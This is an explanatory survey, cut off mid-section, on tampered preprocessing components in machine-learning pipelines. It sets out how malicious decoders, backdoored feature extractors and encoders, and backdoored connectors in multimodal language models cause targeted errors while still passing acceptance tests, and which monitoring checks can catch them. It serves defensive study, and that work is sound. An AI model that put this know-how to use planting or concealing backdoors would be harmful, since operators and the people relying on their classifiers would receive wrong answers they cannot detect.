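# Compromised preprocessing components in machine-learning pipelines, and whether monitoring inputs and outputs can detect them

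## How a component sits between the data and the classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, such as emails into spam or legitimate mail, or photographs of skin lesions into harmless moles or cancer. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples rather than following rules written by a programmer. In many working systems, other software compresses, cleans or summarises the raw data from a camera or sensor before the classifier receives it. That software often comes from a different supplier. Tampering with it can cause wrong answers even when the classifier itself has no fault, and the people who rely on those answers may have no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

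A factory might photograph every part on its production line with a camera whose pictures are too large to send over the plant's network. The factory has therefore bought a codec, a matched pair of programs. One runs in the camera and compresses each picture to a short code, and the other runs on a server and rebuilds a picture from the code. A defect classifier on the server then labels the part sound or faulty. In *Man-in-the-Middle Attacks against Machine Learning Classifiers via Malicious Generative Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2019) give smart manufacturing, where camera images go to a local or online classifier, as an example of a system in which an attacker could stand between the data and the classifier.

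The camera's picture is the raw input x. The component, g, is whatever processes the data before the classifier receives it, and its output is z = g(x). The classifier f maps z to an answer y = f(z), so the factory acts on y = f(g(x)). The operator is the person or organisation that runs f and relies on y. Here g is a codec, which consists of an encoder e that turns the picture into a code c = e(x) and a decoder d that turns the code into a rebuilt picture z = d(c). The two halves may run on different machines, and an attacker may have compromised only one of them. *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) also describes most machine-learning systems as a component followed by a classifier, but it uses f for the component and g for the classifier.

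### What the component does

An encoder maps data to a code, usually a much shorter list of numbers, and researchers call the set of possible codes the latent space. A decoder maps codes back to whatever output the designer wants. Together they form an autoencoder. A classifier's operator needs the reconstructed sample to keep the original's label, which *LatentPoison* (2017) says it does if the encoder and decoder work normally. For a component that returns an image, this means f(g(x)) = f(x), and an operator who has both x and z can check it by running the classifier on each.

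Reconstruction is rarely perfect, though. Wang and colleagues study the variational autoencoder (VAE), a design that also underlies the most prominent learned image codecs. Its encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each number in the code, and its decoder works from a random draw from that distribution. Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the data:

log p(x) ≥ E[log q(x|c)] − KL[p(c|x) ‖ p(c)]

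The expectation E[log q(x|c)] rewards faithful reconstruction. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, penalises codes whose distribution differs much from a standard bell curve. Training has to balance the two, so the rebuilt picture can lose detail. Wang and colleagues found that their rebuilt colour images were blurry even when nobody had tampered with the decoder. A visible difference between x and z is therefore weak evidence of compromise.

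Engineers designed the rules of familiar codecs such as JPEG by hand. A learned codec replaces those rules with neural networks trained on images. According to *Learned Compression for Images and Point Clouds* (2024), learned codecs compress about as well as the standard ones but exceed reasonable limits on computation by a factor of 100 to 10,000, a gap that several groups are trying to close. Designers have mostly tuned learned codecs for human viewers. *CI-ICM* (2026) calls that tuning suboptimal for machine vision and notes that the Moving Picture Experts Group (MPEG) has begun to standardise image and video coding for machines. *An Agentic Framework for Quality-Aware and Scenario-Adaptive Image Compression* (2026) observes that a growing share of visual data now goes to machine-learning systems, which creates the demand for such coding. A codec for machines keeps what the classifier's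 task requires and may drop the rest, so a human inspecting z could have less to go by.

A feature extractor returns a list of numbers, called features or an embedding, rather than an image. In the skin-cancer system that Ji and colleagues use as an illustration, the extractor turns a photograph of a lesion into numbers that describe its texture, and the classifier decides from those numbers alone. In image networks the extractor is usually a stack of convolutional layers, which slide small pattern detectors across the picture and record where edges and shapes occur. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) point out in *BadNets* that such detectors are useful for a wide range of tasks, so developers can take them from one network and reuse them in another. The check that works for a codec, comparing f(x) with f(g(x)), cannot be used here because the classifier f accepts only features and cannot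 run on the original image x.

### Why operators use components made by others

Cost is the main reason developers use networks that someone else has trained. When Gu and colleagues wrote, training a convolutional network often took weeks on many processors, and few businesses owned that much hardware. Two days before the 2017 submission deadline of NIPS, then the largest machine-learning conference, the price of an Amazon machine with 16 graphics processors reached $144 an hour, the maximum possible. Adapting a network that someone else had trained could take a few hours on a single graphics processor. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that the user of a pretrained model does not need a large dataset either, but warns that contamination in one shared model can reach every system that depends on it. ODNI, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, lists the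 outsized role of outsourcing as one of the three concepts that anyone managing supply-chain risk in machine learning has to understand.

To estimate how common reuse was, Ji and colleagues searched GitHub for machine-learning projects active in 2016. They found 16,167, of which 2,220 (13.7%) used at least one of five well-known pretrained image networks. The count is a lower bound on reuse in 2016 because it covers only those five networks. It is also ten years old, so it doesn't show how common reuse is now.

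A developer who reuses a supplier's feature extractor can retrain it together with the new classifier or train only the classifier. In the second case, the operator's system uses the supplier's parameters unchanged. These are the numbers, often millions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how a network behaves.

Public collections of models offered little protection in the early years. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pretrained networks, which held 39 models. Its entries could include a hash, a short fingerprint that stops matching a file if anyone alters it. They found 22 linked entries without one. Another model's hash did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments under it mentioned the mismatch. Gu and colleagues suspect a forgotten update rather than tampering, but apparently either nobody had checked the hash or nobody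 had thought the mismatch worth reporting.

### Backdoors, triggers and adversarial examples

*BadNets* also began research on backdoors in supplied neural networks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls it the first backdoor poisoning attack, although researchers had been corrupting the training data of worm detectors and spam filters since 2006. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who hires someone to train a network or downloads a trained one. The customer does not fully trust the supplier, so they hold back some labelled images and accept the network only if its accuracy on them reaches a target. Gu and colleagues showed that a network could pass this check and still contain behaviour under the supplier's control.

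A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour of this kind. The network works normally until an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then it gives an answer that suits the attacker. NIST adds that the trigger must be rare in ordinary use, or the fault would soon arouse suspicion.

Gu and colleagues tested the idea on American road signs. A clean network had an average accuracy of 90.0%. Three backdoored networks, whose triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, scored 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% on ordinary images, close enough to pass validation. When a stop sign had the trigger on it, about the size of a Post-it note, they labelled it a speed-limit sign in 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of cases. The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and a backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit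 sign with 95% confidence.

The experiment contains the two measures that the field still uses. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define them for a single model. For a pipeline, the composite f(g(·)) takes that model's place:

clean accuracy = Pr[ f(g(x)) = true label of x ]

attack success rate = Pr[ f(g(T(x))) = t ]

Here T(x) is the input x with the trigger added, and t is the answer that the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the system classifies correctly, and attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that it classifies as t. The formula for attack success rate also counts images that truly belong to category t, so a fair measurement excludes them. If the attacker wants any error, the rate is the share of attacked inputs that the system misclassifies. High clean accuracy is not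 evidence against a backdoor, because the images in an ordinary test set don't contain the trigger.

In another *BadNets* experiment, Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for American signs, kept its convolutional layers, and retrained the remaining layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The layers they kept are a feature extractor, a g in the notation above. The new system scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs, while a system built the same way from a network without a backdoor scored 72.7%, so an operator who compared only these scores would have preferred the compromised system. With the trigger present, the compromised system's accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other system. The backdoor's effect was far weaker than on the American signs, but it survived retraining on entirely clean data.

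An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier errs. It requires no tampering with the model. In the definition Wang and colleagues use, the altered input x̂ satisfies f(x̂) ≠ f(x) and ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε, where ‖x̂ − x‖ is the size of the change and ε is a limit small enough that a person would hardly notice the change. Gu and colleagues liken adversarial examples to bugs in models that no one has tampered with, whereas an attacker plants a backdoor on purpose.

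In the setting Wang and colleagues study, nobody alters the raw input. The compromised component g turns an ordinary picture x into an output z that resembles x but that the classifier f gets wrong, so f(g(x)) ≠ f(x) and the pipeline produces its own adversarial examples. Tampering that affects every input and needs no trigger is an always-active compromise. Testing the classifier by itself would not reveal it, but running labelled pictures through the whole pipeline would show the loss of accuracy, provided the test uses the same component that later runs in production.

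### Two ways a component can be hidden

An operator may not know that the component exists. Wang and colleagues describe an attacker who secretly inserts a VAE between the data and the classifier, so that the operator believes f receives x when it receives g(x). In the factory, this would be an extra program on the server that nobody ordered and that alters each rebuilt picture before the classifier loads it. The operator might have all of that program's inputs on file and could make the comparison at any time, but would have no reason to. The first step in defending against this is to list the system's components. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in joint guidance with agencies from seven other countries, tells organisations that managing the risk requires full visibility of their AI systems and suppliers, and asks them to keep a bill of materials, which is a list of everything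 a system is built from.

The operator may also know about the component but have no way to obtain its input. Wang and colleagues give the example of a sensor network that compresses its readings with a VAE, so the receiver gets only the codes. The factory's camera likewise transmits only codes and keeps no pictures, so the server holds c and z but not x. The code is a poor substitute for x because the decoder that turns it into a picture may be the compromised half of the codec. An inventory does not help, because the codec is already on it. Without x, the operator cannot compare the classifier's outputs on x and z, which limits what monitoring can establish.

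### What a monitor can observe

How much a defender can find out depends on which parts of the system are open to view.

| What may be visible | In the factory |
|---|---|
| Raw inputs, x | The pictures as the camera took them |
| Component outputs, z | The rebuilt pictures on the server |
| Final answers, y | The labels "sound" and "faulty" |
| Parameters | The numbers inside the codec's networks |
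| Code | The software that runs those networks |
| Origin | Records of who trained the codec, on what data, and who has handled it since |

Input-output monitoring examines as many of the raw inputs, component outputs and final answers as the operator can get, without looking inside the component. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends it as an ongoing check that can detect outliers, some of which may indicate a backdoor. It also warns that the data used for comparison must be trustworthy. Trustworthy comparison data matters most for feature extractors, because their output means little to a person. A defender can judge this output by comparing it with the output of a reference encoder, which is one that the defender trusts and that was trained independently.

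Black-box access is the ability to submit inputs to a component and see its outputs, without seeing its parameters or code. Unlike passive monitoring, it lets a defender choose the inputs. A monitor on the production line can check only the parts that arrive, while a tester with black-box access can send the codec a picture of a part known to be sound, followed by many slightly different versions of it. White-box access is the ability to read all the parameters and code. NIST defines both terms for attackers, and its white-box attacker also knows the training data. Abbasi and colleagues apply the terms to defenders, which is the sense that matters for monitoring. Neither kind of access supplies provenance, the documented origin and history of a model, its data and its code, so a defender could read every parameter of a codec and still not know who had trained it.

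The factory has z and y for every part that passes the camera, but it has no x from production. It has black-box access to the codec because it can run the codec on a bench with its own test pictures. Its contract determines whether it may read the parameters, which the supplier may well regard as a trade secret.

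## What compromised components have been shown to do

A supplier who tampers with the factory's codec could build in an always-active compromise or a backdoor. Researchers have built both kinds of component in the laboratory and measured their effects. An operator would find very different evidence of each.

### A decoder that misleads the classifier on every picture

Wang and colleagues tested a compromised component that is always active. The attacker could change only the parameters of their codec's decoder, so the encoder was uncompromised. In the factory, the camera would send correct codes, and the program on the server would decode them into pictures that look right to a person but that the classifier labels wrongly.

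The experiments used two standard image collections. MNIST contains handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 by 32 pixels each. Both have ten categories. The classifiers were more than 95% accurate on the digits and more than 80% accurate on the photographs. For each collection, Wang and colleagues prepared ten malicious decoders, one per category, and counted how often each made the classifier answer with its category at four levels of access. The table gives the average success rate of the ten decoders, with the worst and best in brackets.

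| Whose parameters the attacker could read | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and encoder | 97.6% (96.1–99.2%) | 99.6% (99.0–100%) |
| Classifier only | 97.9% (95.7–99.3%) | 99.7% (98.7–100%) |
| Encoder only | 38.2% (17.8–61.5%) | 58.6% (31.1–90.0%) |
| Neither | 37.6% (15.7–56.4%) | 58.1% (24.8–90.0%) |

Access to the encoder changed the attacker's average success rates by less than one percentage point. Access to the classifier mattered far more, because an attacker without it had to work from a substitute classifier, and average success fell to about 38% on the digits and 58% on the photographs. Keeping the classifier's parameters private therefore gives an operator some protection, though the best decoder for photographs still reached 90% success. It gives less protection against an attacker who would accept any wrong answer, because untargeted attacks carried over better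 from the substitute to the real classifier.

The malicious decoder is also fast, taking 0.2 milliseconds per digit and 0.35 milliseconds per photograph, so an operator would be unlikely to notice a delay. It passes each picture to the classifier once, as a normal decoder does. Many other methods of making adversarial examples send the classifier a long series of trial versions of each picture, which an alert operator might spot.

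How far these rates apply to a system like the factory's is uncertain. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 1,024 pixels, while an industrial camera records millions, and Wang and colleagues left attacks on real applications to future work. They also kept only test pictures that the classifier labelled correctly both in the original and after an untampered codec had rebuilt them. This separates the damage done by tampering from that done by ordinary compression, but it means that the success rates do not give the share of all traffic that would go wrong.

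Picture quality is another weak point in the evidence, because even the honest decoder blurred the colour photographs. Wang and colleagues measured each change as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. For the malicious decoder, this averaged 3.9 on the digits and 4.8 on the photographs. An established attack by Carlini and Wagner, which searches for a small change to each picture separately, needed only 0.9 and 0.16. The comparison leaves out the honest decoder, so it does not show how much of the malicious decoder's distance came from tampering rather than blur. Sharper decoder designs already existed in 2019, and Wang and colleagues suggest using them.

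### Feature extractors that fail on chosen inputs

Work on components that misbehave only occasionally began earlier. In 2018, Ji and colleagues presented what they describe as the first systematic study of the security risks of building systems from other people's models. Their attacker supplies a feature extractor without knowing which classifier the operator will attach to it, what data the operator will train on, or whether the operator will also retrain the extractor.

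This attacker also cannot alter the inputs to the finished system. The fault appears on one input the attacker chose in advance, such as a photograph of one patient's lesion, and on slightly noisy or blurred versions of it. Ji and colleagues call this input the trigger, although nobody adds a pattern to it. A monitor that looked for odd patches or stickers would therefore miss it.

The idea was tested in four applications. In three of them, the system classified inputs, and the operator retrained the whole system, including the extractor, on clean data.

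| Application | Operator's data | Accuracy with honest extractor | Success on chosen inputs | Difference in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 3,239 photographs, three diagnoses | 77.2% | 98% | 0.3 points |
| Speech recognition | 4,684 recordings of spoken digits | 82.2% | 96% | under 0.6 points |
| Face verification | 25,000 photographs of 500 people | 90.2% | 97% | 0.3 points |

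The wrong answers had high average confidence, 0.87 out of 1 for the skin photographs and 0.94 for the recordings. An operator who sent only low-confidence cases to a human reviewer would probably have missed most of these errors.

The fourth application was a steering system for a car with three cameras, each with its own feature extractor. Ji and colleagues compromised only the extractor for the centre camera. On the chosen scenes, the squared error in the predicted steering-wheel angle was more than ten times the average on other scenes. The two uncompromised extractors did not prevent the error. On ordinary scenes, the compromise changed the mean squared error by about 0.0011, which is about 6% of the uncompromised system's error of 0.018. Ji and colleagues say this difference could easily come from the randomness of training.

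An operator's design choices gave limited protection. When Ji and colleagues replaced the skin system's classifier with three other designs, the attack's success rate on the chosen photographs ranged from 80% to 99%, and 73% of the compromised extractors worked with every design. Retraining the system further after its accuracy had settled did not remove the fault. When they left the speech system's extractor as supplied and trained only the classifier, the attack succeeded every time, and ordinary accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower than with full retraining.

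Such an attack is narrow, though, because the attacker must know beforehand which photograph or recording will matter and have an example of the category they want the system to report. One extractor could carry faults for ten patients at once, but success on all ten fell to 90% and the difference in accuracy grew to 1.2 points. A supplier could use this method to get one patient misdiagnosed or one face accepted as someone else's, but not to pass any faulty part they liked.

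### An encoder whose fault passes to honest classifiers

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, removed that restriction by using a trigger that works on any picture. They studied encoders trained by self-supervised learning, which uses unlabelled pictures or pictures with captions. Many operators can then build different classifiers on the same encoder. The attacker starts with a clean encoder, some unlabelled pictures and at least one example of the category that the classifier should wrongly report. The attacker never touches the operator's data or the training of the classifier.

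The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner. It covered about 10% of the picture in the smaller experiments and about 5% in those on two publicly released encoders, OpenAI's CLIP and one from Google. In each case, an honest operator trained a new classifier on the encoder's features, using clean labelled pictures.

| Encoder | Operator's task | Clean accuracy, honest encoder | Clean accuracy, compromised encoder | Attack success rate |
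|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small encoder trained on CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | 81.84% | 82.27% | 98.64% |
| Small encoder trained on CIFAR-10 | Everyday objects | 76.14% | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| Google's encoder | Traffic signs | 76.53% | 78.42% | 98.93% |
| Google's encoder | Everyday objects | 95.66% | 95.68% | 99.99% |
| CLIP | Traffic signs | 82.36% | 82.14% | 99.33% |
| CLIP | Everyday objects | 97.09% | 96.69% | 99.81% |

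In four of the six rows, the compromised encoder gave slightly higher accuracy than the uncompromised one. On another task, reading house numbers, tampering raised the small encoder's clean accuracy from 58.50% to as much as 69.32%. Jia and colleagues suspect that the extra training happened to improve the encoder's features for those pictures, many of which contain distracting digits at the edges.

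The house-number results also show why an attack success rate needs a baseline. The attacker's chosen answer was the digit one, the most common in the dataset. A classifier using the uncompromised encoder gave that answer for 37.53% of pictures with the white square, compared with 99.14% for one using the compromised encoder. For traffic signs the baseline was only 2.79%, so nearly all of the measured success there came from the backdoor.

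The classifier inherits the fault because of what it receives. Let r be an ordinary picture of the category t that the attacker wants, say a truck. For any picture x with the trigger added, the compromised encoder returns nearly the same features as it does for r:

g(T(x)) ≈ g(r)

The operator has trained f to recognise trucks from their features, so f(g(r)) = t, and therefore f(g(T(x))) = t as well. The classifier correctly classifies the features it receives, because they are those of a truck.

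By the same reasoning, the attack fails if the operator's classifier mislabels r, because pictures with the trigger then receive that wrong label instead of the attacker's target label. With two of the three truck pictures that Jia and colleagues tried, the attack's success rate dropped to 11.64% and 0.23%. Using all three together brought it back to 99.24%, so an operator cannot rely on this weakness.

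CLIP can also classify pictures without training by the operator, because it includes a text encoder that matches a picture to a written description such as "a photo of a truck". The backdoor still worked when CLIP was used this way, with an attack success rate of 99.96% on everyday objects. Accuracy on clean pictures fell from 94.60% to 92.80%, the largest loss that Jia and colleagues measured on either public encoder.

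### A compromised encoder in image compression

The studies by Ji and Jia concern components that return features. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression via Adaptive Frequency Trigger*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied learned codecs, which return pictures. They altered only the encoder and left the decoder unchanged, the reverse of the arrangement in the 2019 experiments. In the factory, the compromised half would be the program in the camera, and examining the decoder on the server would reveal nothing wrong.

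Their attacker has the finished codec but not its training data. The trigger is a pattern too faint for a person to see, which a separate program computes for each picture and adds before compression. The attacker therefore also needs a way to change the picture digitally before it reaches the encoder, which is harder than putting a sticker on a part. Abbasi and colleagues report that physical triggers such as stickers and sunglasses work well under many conditions but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

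Yu and colleagues measured how the rebuilt pictures affected programs that received them, including a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of a street scene as car, road, building and so on. The attack aimed to make the network label cars as road, and they tested it on 500 street scenes at six compression settings. On average, 71.5% of the pixels that the network had labelled as car became road when the trigger was present. The rate was 76% to 82% at the three strongest compression settings and fell to 58% at the weakest. The pictures rebuilt with the trigger differed very little from those that the codec produced without it. The attacker had prepared the encoder against a different segmentation network, so the effect does not depend on knowing exactly which network the operator runs.

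Another test measured face recognition on 100 pairs of faces. Accuracy was above 90% without the trigger and averaged 28.3% with it, ranging from 3% at the strongest compression to 56% at the weakest. Yu and colleagues present this as a way for people to protect their privacy by removing a face's identity before anyone stores the picture, but it would also keep a face recognition system from doing its job for its operator.

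Yu and colleagues put four backdoors into a single encoder, each with its own trigger, and tested the codec's ordinary compression on 24 standard photographs. They measured quality by the usual peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher means closer to the original. It fell from 31.08 decibels for the uncompromised codec to 30.85 for the compromised one, while the size of the compressed files fell from 0.2749 to 0.2600 bits per pixel. An operator would see slightly smaller files and slightly lower quality, which is a normal tradeoff in compression.

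The four triggers differed in how obvious their effects were. One raised the file size to 9.05 bits per pixel, about 35 times the usual amount, and another ruined the reconstructed picture. A plant would notice the first if it tracked network traffic and the second if it looked at its pictures. The other two changed the segmentation network's labels, from car to road in 78.2% of the relevant pixels and from vegetation to building in 95.3%, and their effects would show up mainly in that network's output.

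Yu and colleagues also tried blurring pictures slightly before compression. The blur raised the ratio from 3.46 to 20.76 decibels for pictures with the trigger that ruins picture quality, and lowered it by about two decibels for clean pictures. When they made the trigger three times as strong, the ratio for pictures with the trigger fell back to 4.08 decibels.

### The same weakness in multimodal models

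Since 2025 much of this research has moved to multimodal language models, which accept pictures or sound as well as text. In a typical model, an encoder turns a picture into features, a small network called a connector or projector converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes an answer. Developers often take the encoder and the language model from public sources and leave both unchanged. The language model corresponds to the classifier f, except that it produces text instead of a label, and the encoder and connector together correspond to g.

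In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, Liu and Zhang (2025) compromised only the vision encoders of two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. When a picture carried an imperceptible trigger, the models almost always described a different picture chosen by the attacker. LLaVA's average score on eight ordinary benchmarks fell by only 1.4 points.

When Liu and Zhang adapted BadEncoder, the older attack, to multimodal models, it succeeded in only 2.2% of cases on a CLIP encoder and ruined LLaVA's ordinary performance, although it worked on MiniGPT-4's encoder. A language model uses far more of the encoder's output than a classifier does, sometimes over 40,000 numbers compared with perhaps 512, and the attacker has to control all of them. A high success rate against classifiers is therefore not good evidence that the same attack works on a multimodal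 model.

The connector is a much smaller target, with about 21 million parameters in LLaVA-1.5, less than 1% of the number in the language model. In *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) considered a case in which a developer gets an uncompromised encoder and language model from their official sources but a compromised connector from someone else. They tested three models, using a harmless fixed sentence as the attacker's output. The attack succeeded at least 99.5% of the time when the same type of input was used to plant and activate the backdoor. It often worked across types too, so that sound could activate a backdoor planted with pictures. Success rates exceeded 95% for most of these combinations, but the lowest was only 61.0%. On ordinary inputs the sentence never appeared, and captioning quality hardly changed.

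The compromised connector contributes less to some of those rates than it appears to. To activate it, the attacker has to compute an alteration to each input, and Wang, Bai and colleagues made the same kind of alteration to inputs for one model with an uncompromised connector. This produced the attacker's sentence in 81.5% of cases with pictures, 98.5% with sound and 99.2% with text. The compromised connector raised the figure for pictures to 99.5% but added almost nothing for sound or text. Its main advantage was that the attacker could prepare the inputs without repeated access to the running system. The text results are also partly artificial, because the experimenters changed the numbers that represent a text inside the system rather than words that a user could type.

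*Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (2026), a paper on repairing such models, also assumes an attacker who can change only the connector and who keeps its behaviour normal on clean pictures. *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends connector backdoors to the newer Qwen3-VL models. *ProjLens* (2026) considers how an honest supplier could deliver a compromised component. An outsider slips a small number of corrupted examples into the data that a model's provider uses for further training, and the provider unknowingly trains the backdoor in.

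### Why ordinary acceptance tests pass

A component with a triggered fault passes the accuracy check that Gu and colleagues described, because the fault barely changes accuracy on ordinary pictures. Ji and colleagues held back 20% of the photographs, or about 648, to test their skin system, so a difference of 0.3 percentage points in accuracy amounts to about two photographs.

Chance alone produces differences larger than the 0.3 points caused by the tampering. The standard error of an accuracy a measured on n photographs, which is the typical size of its random variation, is √(a(1 − a)/n). With a = 0.772 and n = 648, it is about 1.6 points, five times as large. An operator would need about 78,000 labelled photographs to reduce the standard error to 0.15 points. Even then, a shortfall of 0.3 points would not indicate a backdoor, because two untampered systems trained from different random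 starting points can differ by as much.

A larger test set is also unlikely to contain the trigger. If a fraction p of ordinary pictures happened to contain it, the chance that a test of n pictures includes at least one would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose one picture in 100,000 activates the fault. A test of 10,000 pictures would have less than a 10% chance of including one, and nobody would notice one extra error among 10,000. Some triggers, such as those in Yu and colleagues' experiments, exist only because an attacker computes them, so the chance that an ordinary picture contains one is effectively zero.

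Investigators may also suspect the wrong part of the system. In *BadEncoder*, the operator trained the classifier on clean data with sound methods, so an audit of the data, code and training would find no fault. A scanner designed to find backdoors in classifiers also missed the encoder's backdoor. Comparing the supplier's encoder with a clean copy would be more informative, but an operator who had a clean copy could use that instead.

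An always-active component should fail the same test, unless someone installs it after testing. In the 2019 experiments, even the decoders made without access to the classifier reached 38% targeted success on digit pictures that the uncompromised codec had handled without error. After subtracting pictures that truly belonged to the target category, at least a quarter were mislabelled. A hundred labelled pictures would be enough to reveal a loss of accuracy that large.

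### What each kind of compromise leaves visible

The table compares what an operator could observe in each case if the component were always active and about as strong as those in the 2019 experiments.

| Observation | Always-active compromise | Trigger-activated compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier tested by itself | Normal | Normal |
| Ordinary labelled inputs run through the whole pipeline | Accuracy falls sharply | Accuracy barely changes |
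| Mix of answers in production | Shifts, towards a single answer if the attack has a target | Normal unless triggers are frequent |
| Classifier's answers on x and z, where it accepts both | Differ on many inputs | Differ only on triggered inputs |
| Errors that come to light later | Many, on all kinds of input | Few, on cases the attacker chose |

A decoder that made the classifier call every part sound would soon show up in the factory's records. If 2% of parts are normally faulty, a run of 200 parts without one "faulty" label would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, and a run of 1,000 almost never. The plant's managers might still mistake it for an improvement in production. A fall in accuracy is also ambiguous, because a dirty lens, a new lamp or a change of material can cause one. Tampering that is always active is therefore easy to notice but hard to tell from an ordinary fault.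 An operator who has x could tell them apart by comparing the classifier's answers on x and z, since a dirty lens affects both pictures.

A trigger-activated component gives the operator almost nothing to notice. The uncompromised skin system already gave wrong answers for 22.8% of photographs, or about 148 of the 648 in the test set, so one more wrong diagnosis, for the attacker's target, would not stand out. In the factory, a customer might return a faulty part weeks after the system had passed it. An engineer could photograph the part again and run the new picture through the codec, but if the trigger was a sticker that somebody had since removed, the system would now label the part correctly. Only the original picture would still contain the trigger, and the factory's camera does not store its pictures.

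## Runtime checks that use the component's raw inputs

Suppose the factory adds a disk to its camera to keep each original picture for a day. The operator can then compare each original, x, with the codec's output, z. This provides more evidence than any other form of input-output monitoring.

### Comparing the classifier's answers

The direct check is to run the classifier on both pictures and raise an alarm whenever the answers differ:

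f(x) ≠ f(g(x))

The check doesn't require correct answers, so it works on ordinary production images. The malicious decoders that Wang and colleagues built in 2019 would have set it off on most images. The compromised encoder from Yu and colleagues would set it off only when the trigger was present. Their trigger acts on the codec, so an uncompromised street-scene network should still find a car in x, even though it finds road in z.

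The check is impossible when the component is a feature extractor, and it is unreliable if f was trained on reconstructed images and performs poorly on originals. It also fails if the same dishonest supplier tampered with the classifier, because both outputs could then be wrong in the same way.

Uncompromised codecs cause disagreements too. Compression discards detail, and a part that the classifier narrowly judged sound may be classified as faulty once a faint edge has blurred. Suppose an uncompromised codec changes the answer on 2% of pictures, and five of the day's 10,000 pictures carry a trigger. The operator gets about 205 alarms, of which five are real. Raising an alarm only when the classifier is confident in both answers would remove many false alarms, because an uncompromised codec should mostly change answers that had low confidence anyway. The wrong answers in Ji and colleagues'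 experiments had high confidence and would still raise an alarm, but an attacker who knew the rule could aim for low-confidence errors.

An always-active compromise is much easier to detect. If the disagreement rate is 40% where 2% is normal, a hundred pictures are plenty to reveal it. The normal rate has to come from a codec the operator trusts, running at a similar compression level, because a rate measured on the suspect codec would already include the effects of the tampering.

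There is an obvious objection to all this. An operator who has every x at the classifier could classify x and throw the codec away. The check therefore makes most sense where originals are available late, or only for a sample. If the camera keeps a random share s of its pictures, the chance of keeping at least one of m triggered pictures is

1 − (1 − s)ᵐ

With s = 1% and m = 5, that is about 4.9%. The same 1% sample gives the operator 100 originals a day, enough to reveal an always-active compromise the same day.

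### Image scaling, an early case

Nearly every image classifier relies on a scaling function that few operators would think to inventory. It shrinks each picture before classification because most networks accept only one small size, commonly 224 by 224 pixels. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao et al., 2019) showed that an attacker can prepare a large picture whose content changes when it is shrunk, for example from a sheep to a wolf. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the scaling function, and the attack works whatever classifier comes after it. It caused obvious misclassifications in commercial image services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, even though those services did not reveal how they scaled pictures.

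This attack targets an uncompromised component through its input, but a monitor can look for it by comparing x with z. *Decamouflage* (Kim, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) shrinks each picture as the pipeline would, enlarges the result to the original size, and measures how much it differs from the original. An ordinary picture of a sheep comes back slightly blurred, but if the picture hides a wolf, the wolf comes back instead. The paper adds two checks that need only x. One replaces each small block of pixels with its darkest pixel, which tends to expose the hidden picture. The other searches the picture's frequency spectrum for traces of hidden content, a method also used to find secret messages in images.

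Xiao and colleagues had suggested measuring the difference between pictures by comparing their colour histograms, which count how many pixels have each colour, but had not tried it. Kim and colleagues found that histograms did not separate attacked pictures from ordinary ones, but that the average squared difference between pixels and a standard index of structural similarity both did.

The checks' thresholds were set on one image collection and tested on another. When the attacker's algorithm was known, the checks missed 0.2% of attacked images and rejected no ordinary ones. When it was unknown, they missed 0.3% and wrongly rejected 0.1% of ordinary images. The checks took less than 174 milliseconds per image on a desktop computer.

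Those tests used attackers who were not trying to evade the checks. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, also tested adaptive attackers, who know the detection method and try to work around it. Their detectors remained reliable when the attack replaced the whole picture, and performed strongly even when it changed only a small part. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, had already developed a defence that prevents the attack instead of detecting it, and they say it stops every variant. Kim and colleagues objected that switching to safer scaling functions may cause compatibility problems with existing software, and that cleaning out suspicious pixels lowers the quality of the pictures the classifier receives.

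Error rates below 1% are far better than any others in this section, but they depend on conditions that a learned component does not meet. Scaling is a fixed, public function, so a monitor can run its own trusted copy and compute exactly what z should be. The scaling attack also replaces one picture with another, which leaves a large difference in the pixels. A factory that bought a learned codec has no trusted copy to run. Even an uncompromised codec loses detail, and a malicious decoder is designed to produce a z that looks like x. A monitor for such a codec has to compare what the pictures show, as f(x) ≠ f(g(x)) does crudely.

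### Rebuilding a picture from its features

When g returns features instead of a picture, its output cannot be compared directly with its input. One remedy is to rebuild a picture from the features. *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) trains a decoder to do this for a suspect encoder. The reasoning is that a backdoored encoder gives a triggered picture of a cat the features of, say, an aeroplane. A decoder that has learned what pictures normally go with aeroplane features will then produce something other than the cat, and the difference from the original picture reveals the backdoor.

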